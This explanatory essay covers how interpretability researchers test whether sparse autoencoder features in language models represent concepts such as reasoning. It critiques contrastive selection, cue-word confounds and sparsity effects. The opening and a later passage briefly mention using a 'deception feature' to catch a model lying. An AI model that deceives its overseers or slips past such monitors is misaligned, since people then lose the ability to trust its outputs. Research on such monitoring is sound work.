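# Standards of evidence for claims that a model feature represents a concept

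## What it means to say that a feature captures a concept

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers inside it. They have extracted millions of internal patterns, called features, from large language models and named many of them after concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in computer code, deception, and reasoning. Some of these names are supported by a long series of experiments, and others by a reading of about twenty passages of text. A safety team that hopes to catch a model lying by watching its "deception feature" needs to know how much evidence supports the name.

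A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with very many dimensions. Most work on features starts from the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. Under a companion hypothesis, superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another. If that is right, researchers can't identify concepts by reading single numbers from the list and have to find the directions instead.

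The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE: a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. For a list of activations x, the rewriting is

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature, which is a direction in the dictionary. Its coefficient f, which is zero or positive, measures how strongly the feature is present at that token, and b is a constant. Researchers also call f the feature's activation, which is different from the model's activations. Training reduces both the reconstruction error and the total size of the f's, and the pressure on the f's leaves most of them at zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, but on average fewer than 300 were active at any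 one token, and the reconstruction captured at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. The training objective doesn't include concepts, so a feature may not correspond to anything a person would name.

### How a feature gets its label

To find out what concept a feature captures, researchers usually start by running a large body of text through the model, collecting the passages on which the feature is most active, and looking for what they have in common. For one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, essentially all of these passages referred to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so a language model reads the passages and writes a description, and another model uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new text. If the predictions are good, researchers accept the description.

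Because this procedure looks only at activating passages, it shows what a feature responds to but not what it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages resembling a feature's activating ones, then checked whether the feature was active on them. Of 1,347 features with very good description scores, 82 (about 6%) responded to half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new passages does not explain these failures. Human raters judged 79% of a sample that had failed to activate their feature indistinguishable from real activating passages, compared with 83% for passages that had activated it. The 6% figure may not hold for features in general, since only 2,061 of an initial 10,000 passed the filters for testing, and Tian and colleagues concede that the filtering may favour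 simple ones.

An earlier audit of neurons, the network's own units, found worse results. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 neurons with high-scoring automatic labels from GPT-2 XL, an older model. On average, 64% of the test sentences that fitted a label activated the neuron, and only half of the sentences that activated it fitted the label. They also showed how a bad label can get a high score. The scoring used five top-activating passages and five random ones. If a neuron responds only to "2000" but is labelled "the years 2000 and 2001", a random passage will hardly ever contain "2001", so the test almost never checks the incorrect part of the label.

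### Three claims behind one name

Someone who calls a direction "the reasoning feature" may be making any of three claims, each more ambitious than the one before:

1. **Difference.** The feature's activation is higher, on average, in one set of texts than in another.
2. **Detection.** The feature is active wherever the concept occurs, and only there. Huang and colleagues write this out as an "if and only if": for every input in a test set, the activation is above zero exactly when the input falls under the label.
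3. **Use.** The model's later computation treats the feature as standing for the concept, so that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour accordingly.

Philosophers have long distinguished between detecting a property and using that information. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but no part of the tree uses it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that statistical dependence between a state and a property, however strong, does not amount to representation, which requires the system's own operations to be sensitive to what the state is about. Harding's criteria for representation in language models, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, similarly require the system to use the information to perform its task.

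A feature for code errors illustrates the difference between evidence of detection and evidence of use. Templeton and colleagues found that it was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, inactive on the same misspelling in English directions for a walk, and active again on division by zero. This is evidence of detection, and they note that it shows only that the feature responds to bugs. To argue for use, they forced the feature up to three times its maximum value while the model read correct code, and the model produced an error message.

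Harding also requires that a representation be capable of error, although *Representation in large language models* argues against making this a criterion. If she is right, the stronger of the three claims do not always imply the weaker ones. A model might mistake a sincere apology for a manipulative one, and its deception feature would then be active on honest text while still playing the role its name suggests. False alarms therefore count against detection but not necessarily against use. To determine whether they count against use, researchers would have to check whether the model itself made the same mistake.

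Published work tends to blur these distinctions. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) place interpretability claims on a ladder borrowed from the theory of causation, with association at the bottom, the effects of interventions above it, and counterfactuals about a particular case at the top. Claims about difference and detection belong at the bottom because observation alone can settle them, while claims about use belong higher up. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that 53.5% had wording that could suggest more than the method supported. The finding most relevant to feature labels is that, of the 36 claims that rested on observation alone, 23 used words from the top of the ladder, such as "encodes" or "represents".

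These numbers call for some caution because a language model did the main annotation, with human oversight, and the seven models that repeated it agreed only moderately with one another. The coding also took words literally, and many researchers write "encodes" when they mean only that someone can decode the concept from the activations. Without the most conventional phrasings, the overall share falls to 47%. Joshi and colleagues blame an unsettled vocabulary and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

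Vocabulary is probably only part of the explanation. Interventions require many experiments and people to judge the outputs, whereas comparing two sets of texts takes little work. The label given to a feature also leaves out the comparison behind it. If the honest texts in a study also happen to be the formal ones, "honesty" and "formality" fit the feature equally well. Once the researcher picks "honesty", the feature is known by that name and the comparison is forgotten.

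### When a feature would deserve the name "reasoning"

Reasoning is the concept on which this problem has had the closest study. Several groups have picked out "reasoning features" because they are more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text, which establishes a difference. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set out what such a feature would have to do before they would call it genuine. It must meet three criteria:

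- **Reasoning specificity.** The feature activates reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on text that does not.
- **Non-spurious correlation.** The feature stays inactive on non-reasoning text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- **Semantic invariance.** The feature's activation stays stable under paraphrase. New vocabulary, tone or presentation should make little difference as long as the logic is the same.

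Ma and colleagues call the definition intentionally strict, and a feature that responds partly to a stock phrase and partly to the reasoning around it would indeed fail. They acknowledge that their tests do not rule out such mixed features, or reasoning that is spread over many features. The definition is lenient in another respect, because all three criteria concern when the feature is active, not what the model does with it. Meeting all three would be good evidence that a feature detects reasoning, but would leave open whether the model uses the feature.

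### A detector for the word "wait"

The word "wait" is common in transcripts of models' reasoning, typically where the model catches a mistake. Suppose a feature responds only to this word. Texts can be divided into four kinds by whether they contain reasoning and whether they contain this cue. The table gives an invented example of each kind, with the feature's activation on four texts of that kind. A text's score is the highest activation on any of its tokens, a rule Ma and colleagues also use, so a single "wait" can set the score for a whole passage.

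| | "Wait" present | "Wait" absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning present** | "So x is 4. Wait, −4 squared is 16 too." Scores: 6, 8, 8, 10 | "Both 4 and −4 give 16 when squared, so x has two values." Scores: 0, 0, 2, 2 |
| **Reasoning absent** | "Wait for the beep, then leave your name." Scores: 6, 8, 8, 10 | "The shop sells bread and milk." Scores: 0, 0, 2, 2 |

Suppose a researcher collects only reasoning with "wait" and ordinary text without it (the upper left and lower right cells), and counts the feature as active when its activation is above 5. The feature is active on all four reasoning texts and on none of the four ordinary texts. Its sensitivity (the share of texts with the concept that activate it) and specificity (the share of texts without the concept that leave it inactive) are therefore both 4 out of 4.

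Two other measures, Cohen's d and ROC-AUC, don't use a cut-off. Cohen's d is the difference between the two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation, a kind of average of the spread within each group. Here the pooled standard deviation is about 1.41, so d is (8 − 1) / 1.41, or roughly 4.95. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it, with ties counting half. The reasoning text scores higher in all 16 possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 1, the maximum.

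The remaining two cells undo all of this. "Wait for the beep" is a false positive, a text without the concept that activates the feature. The sentence about 4 and −4 is a false negative, a text with the concept that fails to activate it. With all 16 texts in the sample, the reasoning texts and the other texts have exactly the same eight scores:

| Measure | Two cells sampled | All four cells sampled |
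|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 4 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| Specificity | 4 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| Cohen's d | 4.95 | 0 |
| ROC-AUC | 1 | 0.5 (chance) |

The two columns show the same feature and differ only in the choice of texts. The criteria of Ma and colleagues fit this table quite closely. The ban on spurious correlation tests the lower left cell, and semantic invariance tests the upper right one, since rewriting a solution without "wait" moves it there. Their cut-offs for counterexamples are stricter than the simple threshold of 5. A false positive must score above half of the feature's highest score on the original reasoning texts, and a false negative must score below a twentieth of it. If the highest score is 10, those limits are 5 and 0.5, and the reasoning texts that scored 2 would count as neither.

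Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" in a different sense from the table above. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* expresses their sense in symbols as the probability that the concept is relevant given that the feature is active. The two measures can differ greatly for a rare concept. Suppose 100 passages out of 100,000 mention a bridge, and a feature is active on all of those and on 1% of the rest. Its specificity in the table's sense is 99%, but only 100 of the 1,099 passages on which it is active, about 9%, mention a bridge.

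Real collections of text rarely lack either reasoning texts without the cue or other texts with it, but they often contain few of them, which is harder to notice. Suppose "wait" appears in 70 of 100 reasoning texts and 5 of 100 web texts, and the feature is 1 when the word is present and 0 otherwise. The feature is then active on none of the 30 reasoning texts without "wait" and on all 5 web texts with it. Yet as a detector of reasoning it has a sensitivity of 70%, a specificity of 95%, a ROC-AUC of 0.825 and a Cohen's d of about 1.8, more than twice the conventional threshold for a large effect. Anyone who saw only these figures, and not the counts split by cue, could reasonably take the feature for a decent, slightly noisy detector of reasoning.

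## Comparison with general web text

Real candidates for the name "reasoning feature" separate reasoning from other text less well, on average, than the invented "wait" detector above. Researchers find these candidates by contrastive selection, which means choosing the features whose activations differ most between text with the concept and text without it. Ma and colleagues used general web text as the text without reasoning, and they ran the selection in five steps:

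1. They took 1,000 texts from a reasoning dataset and 1,000 from the Pile, a collection of English text from 22 sources, including academic writing, books, reference works and web pages. They used two reasoning datasets, one at a time. The first, s1K-1.1, consists of 1,000 hard mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions ("traces") by the models Gemini and DeepSeek-R1. The second, General Inquiry CoT, has about 6,000 questions on science, logic puzzles, everyday decisions and philosophy, also with the reasoning written out.
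2. They cut every text to 64 tokens.
3. They ran each text through the model and recorded every feature's highest activation on any token.
4. They calculated Cohen's d for each feature. They dropped features with a d below 0.3, a ROC-AUC below 0.6, or a difference that could plausibly be chance given how many features they were testing.
5. They ranked the remaining features by d and kept the top 100.

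The dictionaries for the Gemma-3 models contain 16,384 features, so the candidates are the top 0.6%.

Cutting the texts to equal length matters because, under the rule in step 3, a longer text gives a feature more chances to reach a high value. A feature that is active on a random 1% of tokens will be active somewhere in 47% of 64-token passages but in practically every 1,000-token passage. Without the cut, almost any feature would look like a reasoning feature just because reasoning traces are long.

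Truncating traces can also remove most of the reasoning. In a trace printed in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2025), a DeepSeek-R1 model begins by restating the problem and takes about 1,500 tokens to convert one point to polar coordinates. If Ma and colleagues kept the first 64 tokens of each trace, as the word "truncated" in their appendix suggests, much of their reasoning sample consists of such openings and contains little deduction.

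### How large the differences are

Ma and colleagues ran their main experiments in 14 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a reasoning dataset. The mean d of the top 100 features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043, which is medium to large by convention. In three further models, the lowest mean was 0.602. For one of these models, Gemma-2-9B on s1K, the published counts add up to only 78 features, so apparently fewer than 100 passed the cut-offs.

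The claim that the groups differ is secure, because chance can't explain differences this large. With 1,000 texts in each group, the d of a feature with no real difference would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.045, and the largest d among 16,384 such features would be roughly 0.18.

The features detect reasoning text less reliably. When Ma and colleagues ranked the features of Gemma-3-4B by ROC-AUC instead, the top 100 had a mean d of 0.830 and a mean ROC-AUC of 0.667. On an average feature in that group, a random reasoning text would outscore a random web text only about two times in three. The candidates are also quite active on web text. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, their mean activation was 416.5 on web text and 558.3 on reasoning text. A few features with very large activations dominate those means, and the medians are proportionally further apart, at 26.2 and 144.2.

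Suppose that a feature's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in texts with and without reasoning, and that d is 0.83. A threshold at the mean of the reasoning texts flags half of them. It also flags 20.3% of the other texts, because it lies 0.83 standard deviations above their mean. If half of all texts contained reasoning, as in the selection sample, 71% of the flagged texts would contain it. If only 5% of texts contained reasoning, the feature would flag 250 of the 500 reasoning texts in a sample of 10,000, along with about 1,930 of the 9,500 others. Only about 11.5% of the flagged texts would then contain reasoning.

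| Assumptions | Reasoning texts flagged (of 500) | Other texts flagged (of 9,500) | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.83, threshold at the reasoning mean | 250 | 1,931 | 11.5% |
| d = 0.83, threshold one standard deviation higher | 79 | 319 | 20% |
| d = 0.61, threshold at the reasoning mean | 250 | 2,573 | 9% |

A stricter threshold makes the alarms more trustworthy, but the feature then misses 84% of the reasoning. The last row is included because the measured ROC-AUC was 0.667, which corresponds to a d of 0.61 for normal distributions, whereas a d of 0.83 would give 0.72. Real activations are far from normal, with many low values and a few very high ones, so the table is an illustration, not an estimate for any actual feature. A monitor could combine many features and do better than any one of them, but the label "reasoning feature" is a claim about a single feature. A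 typical candidate is a poor detector of reasoning, regardless of whether it responds to the reasoning or to the wording.

### Two datasets, two lists of features

If the top features tracked reasoning in general, both reasoning datasets should yield mostly the same ones. Ma and colleagues compared the two lists of 100 features for six combinations of a Gemma-3 model and a layer. The Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, ranged from 0.058 to 0.190. This means the lists shared between 11 and 32 features.

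That overlap is still far more than chance, since two random lists of 100 from 16,384 would share fewer than one feature on average. Part of the mismatch may arise because competition mathematics and everyday decisions call for different kinds of reasoning, in which case a feature for algebraic deduction would not belong on the second list. Fixed-length lists also exaggerate the disagreement, because a feature ranked 90th on one dataset and 110th on the other counts as a miss. Calculating d on one dataset for the features chosen on the other would be more informative. Still, a researcher who had used only s1K would have called at least 68 features "reasoning features" that don't make the top 100 on the other dataset, and could not have learned this from the s1K results.

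### When the comparison text defines the concept

An unmatched comparison can be adequate if researchers can tell where the concept occurs without relying on the feature. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an SAE on a one-layer language model and found a feature for Arabic script. Arabic letters have their own character codes, so a short program can find them. According to the forum post *Interpretable Analysis of Features Found in Open-source Sparse Autoencoder (partial replication)*, the team checked the feature's specificity with a log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a piece of text is as Arabic script with how probable it is in text generally. They could then see how much of the text at each level of the feature's activation was likely to be Arabic. Ordinary training data was sufficient because the definition of the concept did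 not depend on which texts they had collected.

No short program can identify reasoning in text, so contrastive selection labels texts by source. Texts from s1K or General Inquiry CoT count as reasoning, and texts from the Pile count as non-reasoning. A feature can therefore get a high d by responding to any difference between the sources, whether or not that difference involves reasoning.

General web text does rule out some explanations. A feature that responds to commas, to common English words or to the beginning of any text will score about the same in both groups and drop out. Because the Pile covers so many subjects, a peculiarity of one subject on the non-reasoning side can't account for the difference either. But the reasoning side is narrow, and a good deal else differs along with the reasoning:

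- **Genre.** The traces are all worked answers to questions, and few web pages are.
- **First person.** Many of the General Inquiry passages that Ma and colleagues print as strong activators contain "I need to" or "I should".
- **Notation.** s1K is mathematics throughout, and most of the Pile isn't.
- **Format.** The traces tend to go through numbered or clearly marked steps.
- **Authorship.** Language models wrote the s1K traces, while people wrote most of the Pile.

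Some web pages contain mathematical notation or first-person planning, but like the web texts with "wait" in the earlier example, they are too rare in a random sample to lower a feature's d much.

Some web text also contains reasoning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that the Pile is suitable because it has no explicit traces of step-by-step thinking. However, arguments in plain academic prose, with no "wait" or "I need to", could help distinguish a feature for reasoning from a feature for the usual wording of reasoning, and this comparison treats them as text without reasoning. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 web passages contain such arguments. A perfect reasoning feature, which is 1 on every text with reasoning and 0 elsewhere, would be active on all 1,000 traces and on those 100 passages, giving a d of about 4.2. A feature for first-person planning that is active on all the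 traces and on 10 web passages would have a d of about 14, and would rank well above the perfect reasoning feature.

This also limits what Ma and colleagues can conclude from their later tests, in which no candidate was genuine. If the selection favours features that represent wording, a better feature could rank below the top 100, where nobody tested it. They were examining a practice common in earlier work, and they restrict their conclusions to the candidates that this kind of selection produces, so the limitation does not undermine their criticism. However, their result is weak evidence about whether reasoning features exist at all.

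A model processing text that contains reasoning is also not necessarily reasoning itself. The Gemma models in these experiments were reading solutions by Gemini and DeepSeek-R1. A reader can follow a worked solution without solving the problem, and a model may be able to predict the next word of a proof from its style. Even a perfect detector of written reasoning might therefore be inactive when the model solves a problem without writing out the steps.

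### An earlier warning from BERT

Researchers had met the same problem before SAEs came into use. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues ran a large set of sentences through BERT, a language model from 2018, and looked at those that most activated a chosen neuron in its final layer. These sentences seemed to share a pattern. When the researchers repeated the exercise with another dataset, the same neuron seemed to stand for something else. They observed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets, according to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023).

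A likely cause, according to the survey, is that sentences in BERT's activation space cluster by dataset, so distinctly that a simple classifier can tell with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from. The most activating sentences in one dataset thus come from one region of the space, and what they share may be a property of that region. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same effect for linear combinations of activations, which include feature directions, so studying directions instead of neurons doesn't solve the problem by itself. They distinguished directions that have a meaning only locally, or only within one dataset, from global directions, which keep their meaning everywhere, and the survey reports some evidence that BERT has global directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues advised testing every hypothesis on several datasets.

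Ma and colleagues found largely different features for the same concept, reasoning, when they used different datasets, whereas in BERT a single neuron seemed to represent different concepts depending on the dataset.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that a single diverse collection can do the job of several datasets when studying neurons that predict a particular next token. The top passages for each neuron came from at least two parts of the Pile, which makes a consistent pattern more meaningful. But the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text. For the candidate reasoning features, diversity in the non-reasoning text helps little. A researcher would need several reasoning datasets that differ in subject, style and author, and would keep only the features that stand out in all of them.

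### ReasonScore: comparing parts of the same trace

Galichin and colleagues scored their features without using web text. Their method, ReasonScore, compares some parts of reasoning traces with other parts of the same traces, so both sides of the comparison have much the same genre, notation and authorship.

To decide which parts to look at, they first compared DeepSeek-R1's traces in the OpenThoughts-114k dataset with the written step-by-step solutions to the same problems, looking for words that were much more frequent in the traces. They removed most words that are common in books and chose ten of the rest by hand: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". They kept "but", even though it is common, because earlier research had linked it to reasoning.

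For each feature, they then calculated

ReasonScore = (share near the ten words) × H^0.7 − (share elsewhere)

"Near" means from two tokens before one of the words to three tokens after it. The feature's share is its average activation in those places divided by the sum of the averages for all features. H measures how evenly the feature's activation is spread over the ten words. It is 1 if the spread is perfectly even and 0 if the feature is active near only one of them. A feature that is equally active near two of the words and inactive near the rest has an H of 0.30, which reduces the first term to 43% of its size.

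The factor H lowers the score of a feature that detects only "wait", but by less than one might expect. In a phrase like "But wait, maybe", three of the ten words appear within a few tokens of one another, so a feature that responds to one of them also counts as active near the other two.

Galichin and colleagues calculated the score for a 65,536-feature SAE on 10 million tokens of reasoning traces. They kept the top 0.3%, about 200 features, read examples for each, and judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection. The examples all came from reasoning traces, so reading them could not show whether the features stay inactive in other kinds of text. Ma and colleagues later included the same SAE in their experiments.

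Unlike a comparison with web text, the method controls for subject and genre, but it selects features by their response to cue words. A feature that responded only to the ten words would therefore be close to an ideal candidate. The words are also a doubtful guide to reasoning in general. A written step-by-step solution contains reasoning too, so the words that distinguish a trace from it are signs of thinking aloud, such as hesitation and changes of plan. They fit labels such as "uncertainty" and "reflection" better than "reasoning".

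Galichin and colleagues defended the ten words by showing that the model's performance depends on them. They blocked the model from writing these words while it worked on three sets of test questions, then repeated the test, blocking each of ten random sets of ten words instead.

| Test | No ban | Ten reasoning words banned | Random words banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 53.3% | 20.0% | 48.6% |
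| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 93.2% | 86.6% | 89.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.0% | 41.9% | 48.5% |

The drop on AIME is large, although the test has only 30 problems. On MATH-500, the random words account for more than half of the drop. The results suggest that a model has trouble backtracking from a mistake when it can't write words like "wait" or "but". They do not show that any of the 46 features responds to more than the words themselves.

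Another of their comparisons is more directly relevant to that because it changes the model while keeping the text fixed. They trained an SAE on web text using Llama-3.1-8B, a model without special training in reasoning. They then trained it further on reasoning traces, on activations from the reasoning model, or on both, and counted how many of the 46 features had a close match in each version of the SAE. None had a match at the start or after only the model was changed. When only the text was changed, 4% had a match. When both were changed, 51% or 60% did, depending on which was changed first.

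The 4% figure is evidence against the view that these features simply detect words. "Wait" and "perhaps" are in the traces whichever model reads them, so a word detector should have turned up in the original model's dictionary too. The evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because a "match" required two directions to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. If the extra training had rotated the direction for "wait", the count would have missed it, as Galichin and colleagues acknowledge. Even in the final stage, which used the same kind of model and data that had produced the 46 features, the measure failed to find at least 40% of them.

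### Matched comparison texts

A matched comparison text resembles the reasoning text in everything except the reasoning. Chen, Plaat and van Stein partly achieved this match in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*. They gave two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, the same school mathematics problems with and without three worked examples placed first to encourage step-by-step reasoning. The subject, notation and difficulty of the problem therefore can't explain a difference in activations. They read the activations at the last token of the prompt, when the model was about to solve a problem rather than reading a finished solution.

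The worked examples remain a confound. They make the first version longer and fill it with step-by-step solutions, so the activation of a feature that represents "a worked solution appeared earlier" would differ between the versions as much as that of a feature for reasoning. Adding three examples with only final answers before the second version would remove part of this difference.

For each trace in s1K, a researcher could produce several matched texts. The non-reasoning side would include the final answer alone, in the same notation, and a first-person description by the same model of what the problem asks, with no attempt to solve it. The reasoning side would include a terse proof with no first person and no "wait". A feature for notation would then be about as active on the bare answer as on the trace, and a feature for first-person planning would be more active on the description than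 on the proof. Both would lose most of their d at the selection stage, and the features that did reach the top 100 would be better candidates for the more demanding tests.

Researchers can only match texts for the differences they have thought of, and a language model that writes thousands of comparison texts may give them a style that a feature can pick up. Matching also requires researchers to decide which texts contain reasoning, a decision they can avoid with general web text. This can be difficult because a description of a problem can easily turn into an attempt to solve it. If human readers can't agree on which texts contain reasoning, researchers can't use a feature's score on those texts to show that it detects reasoning.

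## Why sparse autoencoders may pick up cues instead of concepts

Better comparison texts would help only if the dictionary contains a feature for reasoning. Ma and colleagues give a theoretical reason to doubt that it does. They argue that the pressure to use few features at a time favours a cue that looks the same in every reasoning trace over the reasoning itself, which varies from trace to trace.

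### The sparsity theorem

The argument treats the activation for a piece of reasoning text as the sum of two parts:

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue such as "wait", and a is its strength, which is constant across traces. The random part g represents everything that differs between traces, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. It varies over k − 1 directions, all at right angles to v₁ and to one another. Its component in each direction follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/(k − 1), so the average squared length of g is 1 however many directions there are. The cue's energy, meaning its squared length, is a², and the average energy of the rest is b².

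Ma and colleagues then assume a perfect dictionary, with one feature for each of the k directions. All that remains is to find the coefficients z that minimise

(squared reconstruction error) + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the coefficients)

where λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. Because the directions are at right angles, each coefficient can be worked out separately. If the activation has a component x in some direction, the best z minimises (x − z)² + λ|z|. For positive z, the slope of this expression is 2(z − x) + λ, which is zero at z = x − λ/2. If x lies between −λ/2 and λ/2, the minimum is at z = 0. The penalty therefore moves every component towards zero by λ/2 and wipes out those that were smaller than that to begin with. Statisticians call this soft-thresholding.

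The cue keeps max(a − λ/2, 0). The average recovered energy of the rest is at most

b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

The quantity u is the threshold, λ/2, divided by the typical size of one component, b/√(k − 1). Spreading the same energy over more directions makes each component smaller but leaves the threshold unchanged, so fewer components exceed it.

Suppose that a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2. The cue and the rest then start with equal energy, and the threshold is 0.1. The cue keeps 0.9 of its size, or 81% of its energy, for any value of k. The rest does much worse:

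| Directions (k − 1) | Typical component | Components above the threshold | Recovered energy, upper bound | Recovered energy, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | about 32 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.05 | about 18 | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| 900 | 0.033 | about 2 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

The last column comes from an exact formula in the proof, which Ma and colleagues simplify to get the bound. The bound is loose, so the loss is even greater than it implies.

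They prove a similar result for Top-K SAEs, which have no such penalty but keep only the K largest coefficients and set the others to zero. The cue keeps its full strength if it is among the K largest, which is almost certain when the rest is spread thinly. If K stays fixed while the number of directions grows, the recovered share of the rest approaches zero. Keeping that share constant would require K to grow almost in proportion to the number of directions. With realistic numbers, though, the loss can be moderate. Of 900 components, the 100 largest carry about 47% of the energy on average, although an SAE that used 100 features for this would have few left for anything else in the text.

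### The SAEs that Ma and colleagues tested

The theorem in the main text concerns an L1 penalty, which penalizes the size of the coefficients. Researchers already knew that this penalty makes coefficients too small. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls the effect "shrinkage" and proposes a design that limits it. Newer SAEs mostly avoid the L1 penalty. The Gemma-3 dictionaries, which account for 12 of the 14 main configurations, come from *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). They use the JumpReLU activation function, which leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the others to zero. Their penalty depends on how many features are active, not on how large their values are. According to *Llama Scope* (2024), the SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B use a Top-K rule and those for Gemma-2 use JumpReLU.

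This change weakens the asymmetry but doesn't remove it. If components above 0.1 keep their full value, the diffuse part in the example above retains about 80% of its energy when spread over 100 directions, 26% over 400 and 3% over 900, while the cue retains all of its energy. Sparsity still disadvantages the diffuse part, but the loss becomes severe only when the reasoning is spread over several hundred directions.

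Researchers could test this mechanism fairly directly. McDougall and colleagues released dictionaries of the same width, with targets of 10, 50 and 150 active features per token, for two of the Gemma-3-4B layers that Ma and colleagues studied. If sparsity excludes reasoning features, candidate features from the dictionaries with higher targets should depend less on cues.

### What the model assumes about reasoning

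In the model, only the cue has its own direction. If all reasoning shared a stable component of strength c, in addition to the cue and the variation, soft-thresholding would reduce that component to c − λ/2, just as it does the cue. With c = 1 and λ = 0.2, the reasoning feature would also keep 0.9 of its size. The theorem therefore shows what happens to reasoning if it is diffuse, but doesn't establish whether reasoning is diffuse.

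Even without the sparsity penalty, no single feature would track reasoning. With λ = 0, the perfect dictionary recovers the whole activation, but v₁ is still the only direction with the same value in every trace. The values along the other directions vary in sign and average zero. The lack of a reasoning feature therefore follows from the model's assumptions about reasoning, while the penalty explains why the SAE would lose the diffuse part.

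The choice of a normal distribution also matters. Sparse coding works when each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, and variation that is equally likely to point in any direction lacks that structure. Actual reasoning may well have some of it. If most traces consist of a limited number of moves, such as splitting a problem into cases, checking an answer or looking for a counterexample, a dictionary could give each move its own feature and represent a passage with two or three of them. There would still be no general reasoning feature, but the sparsity penalty would not suppress the features for particular kinds of reasoning.

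Another simplification is to assume a perfect dictionary with directions at right angles. Under the superposition hypothesis, the directions overlap and interfere. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analysed this case without an L1 penalty and found that an SAE generally recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse, so that hardly any two are active together. In one of their examples, three features with true strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 share two dimensions, and the second and third point in opposite directions. Those two largely cancel, so the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and the strongest feature looks weaker than the first. This loss depends on which features interfere, so it could affect a stable cue as easily as any other feature.

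Ma and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the model intentionally simplified, note that it leaves out how SAEs are trained, and describe the theory's value as "motivational". The theory gives a reason to suspect that features picked by contrast respond to cues, but experiments have to confirm that suspicion.

### Evidence that some reasoning has a stable direction

Without using an SAE, researchers can check the assumption that reasoning is diffuse. Averaging activations over many traces cancels random variation and leaves only what is stable. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, used such averages to study backtracking, where a model drops one line of thought and tries another. They took the average activation of a DeepSeek-R1 model about 8 to 13 tokens before it backtracked and subtracted the average over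 its traces in general. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" more often.

This direction seems to be more than a cue direction. Ward and colleagues also computed it from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the reasoning model's base model, on the same traces. The base version worked about as well on the reasoning model, even though it did not directly raise the probability of words such as "wait". They concluded that the direction captures something more abstract. But it is a poor detector of backtracking. It was present across much of the text, sometimes without any backtracking, and absent in some places where the model did backtrack. They suspect it is one of several signals the model combines.

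*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) extends these findings to other behaviours. Adding or subtracting directions in two DeepSeek-R1 models increased or reduced backtracking, expressions of uncertainty and the testing of examples on 50 new tasks. Most of the behaviours had distinct directions. Together, these results count against the assumption that only the cues in reasoning are stable. They are consistent with several components of reasoning having their own directions, none of which represents reasoning as a whole.

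A direction like the one Ward and colleagues found might also be missing from the Gemma-3 dictionaries for a reason unrelated to cues. Besides the main sparsity penalty, McDougall and colleagues penalised features that are active very often, and an aggressive version of this penalty removed every feature active on more than 10% of tokens. A signal present throughout a model's reasoning could exceed that limit if the training text contained enough reasoning.

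Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that sparsity is not the whole explanation in *Beyond Token Scale*. They trained several SAEs on one layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, with the same training text, dictionary size and average number of active features. Two SAEs encoded each token separately, as usual. Another, called Mean-Chunk, encoded the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. When they removed the cue words from passages with backtracking, Mean-Chunk still detected backtracking in 66% of the passages, while the two token-level SAEs detected it in under 5%.

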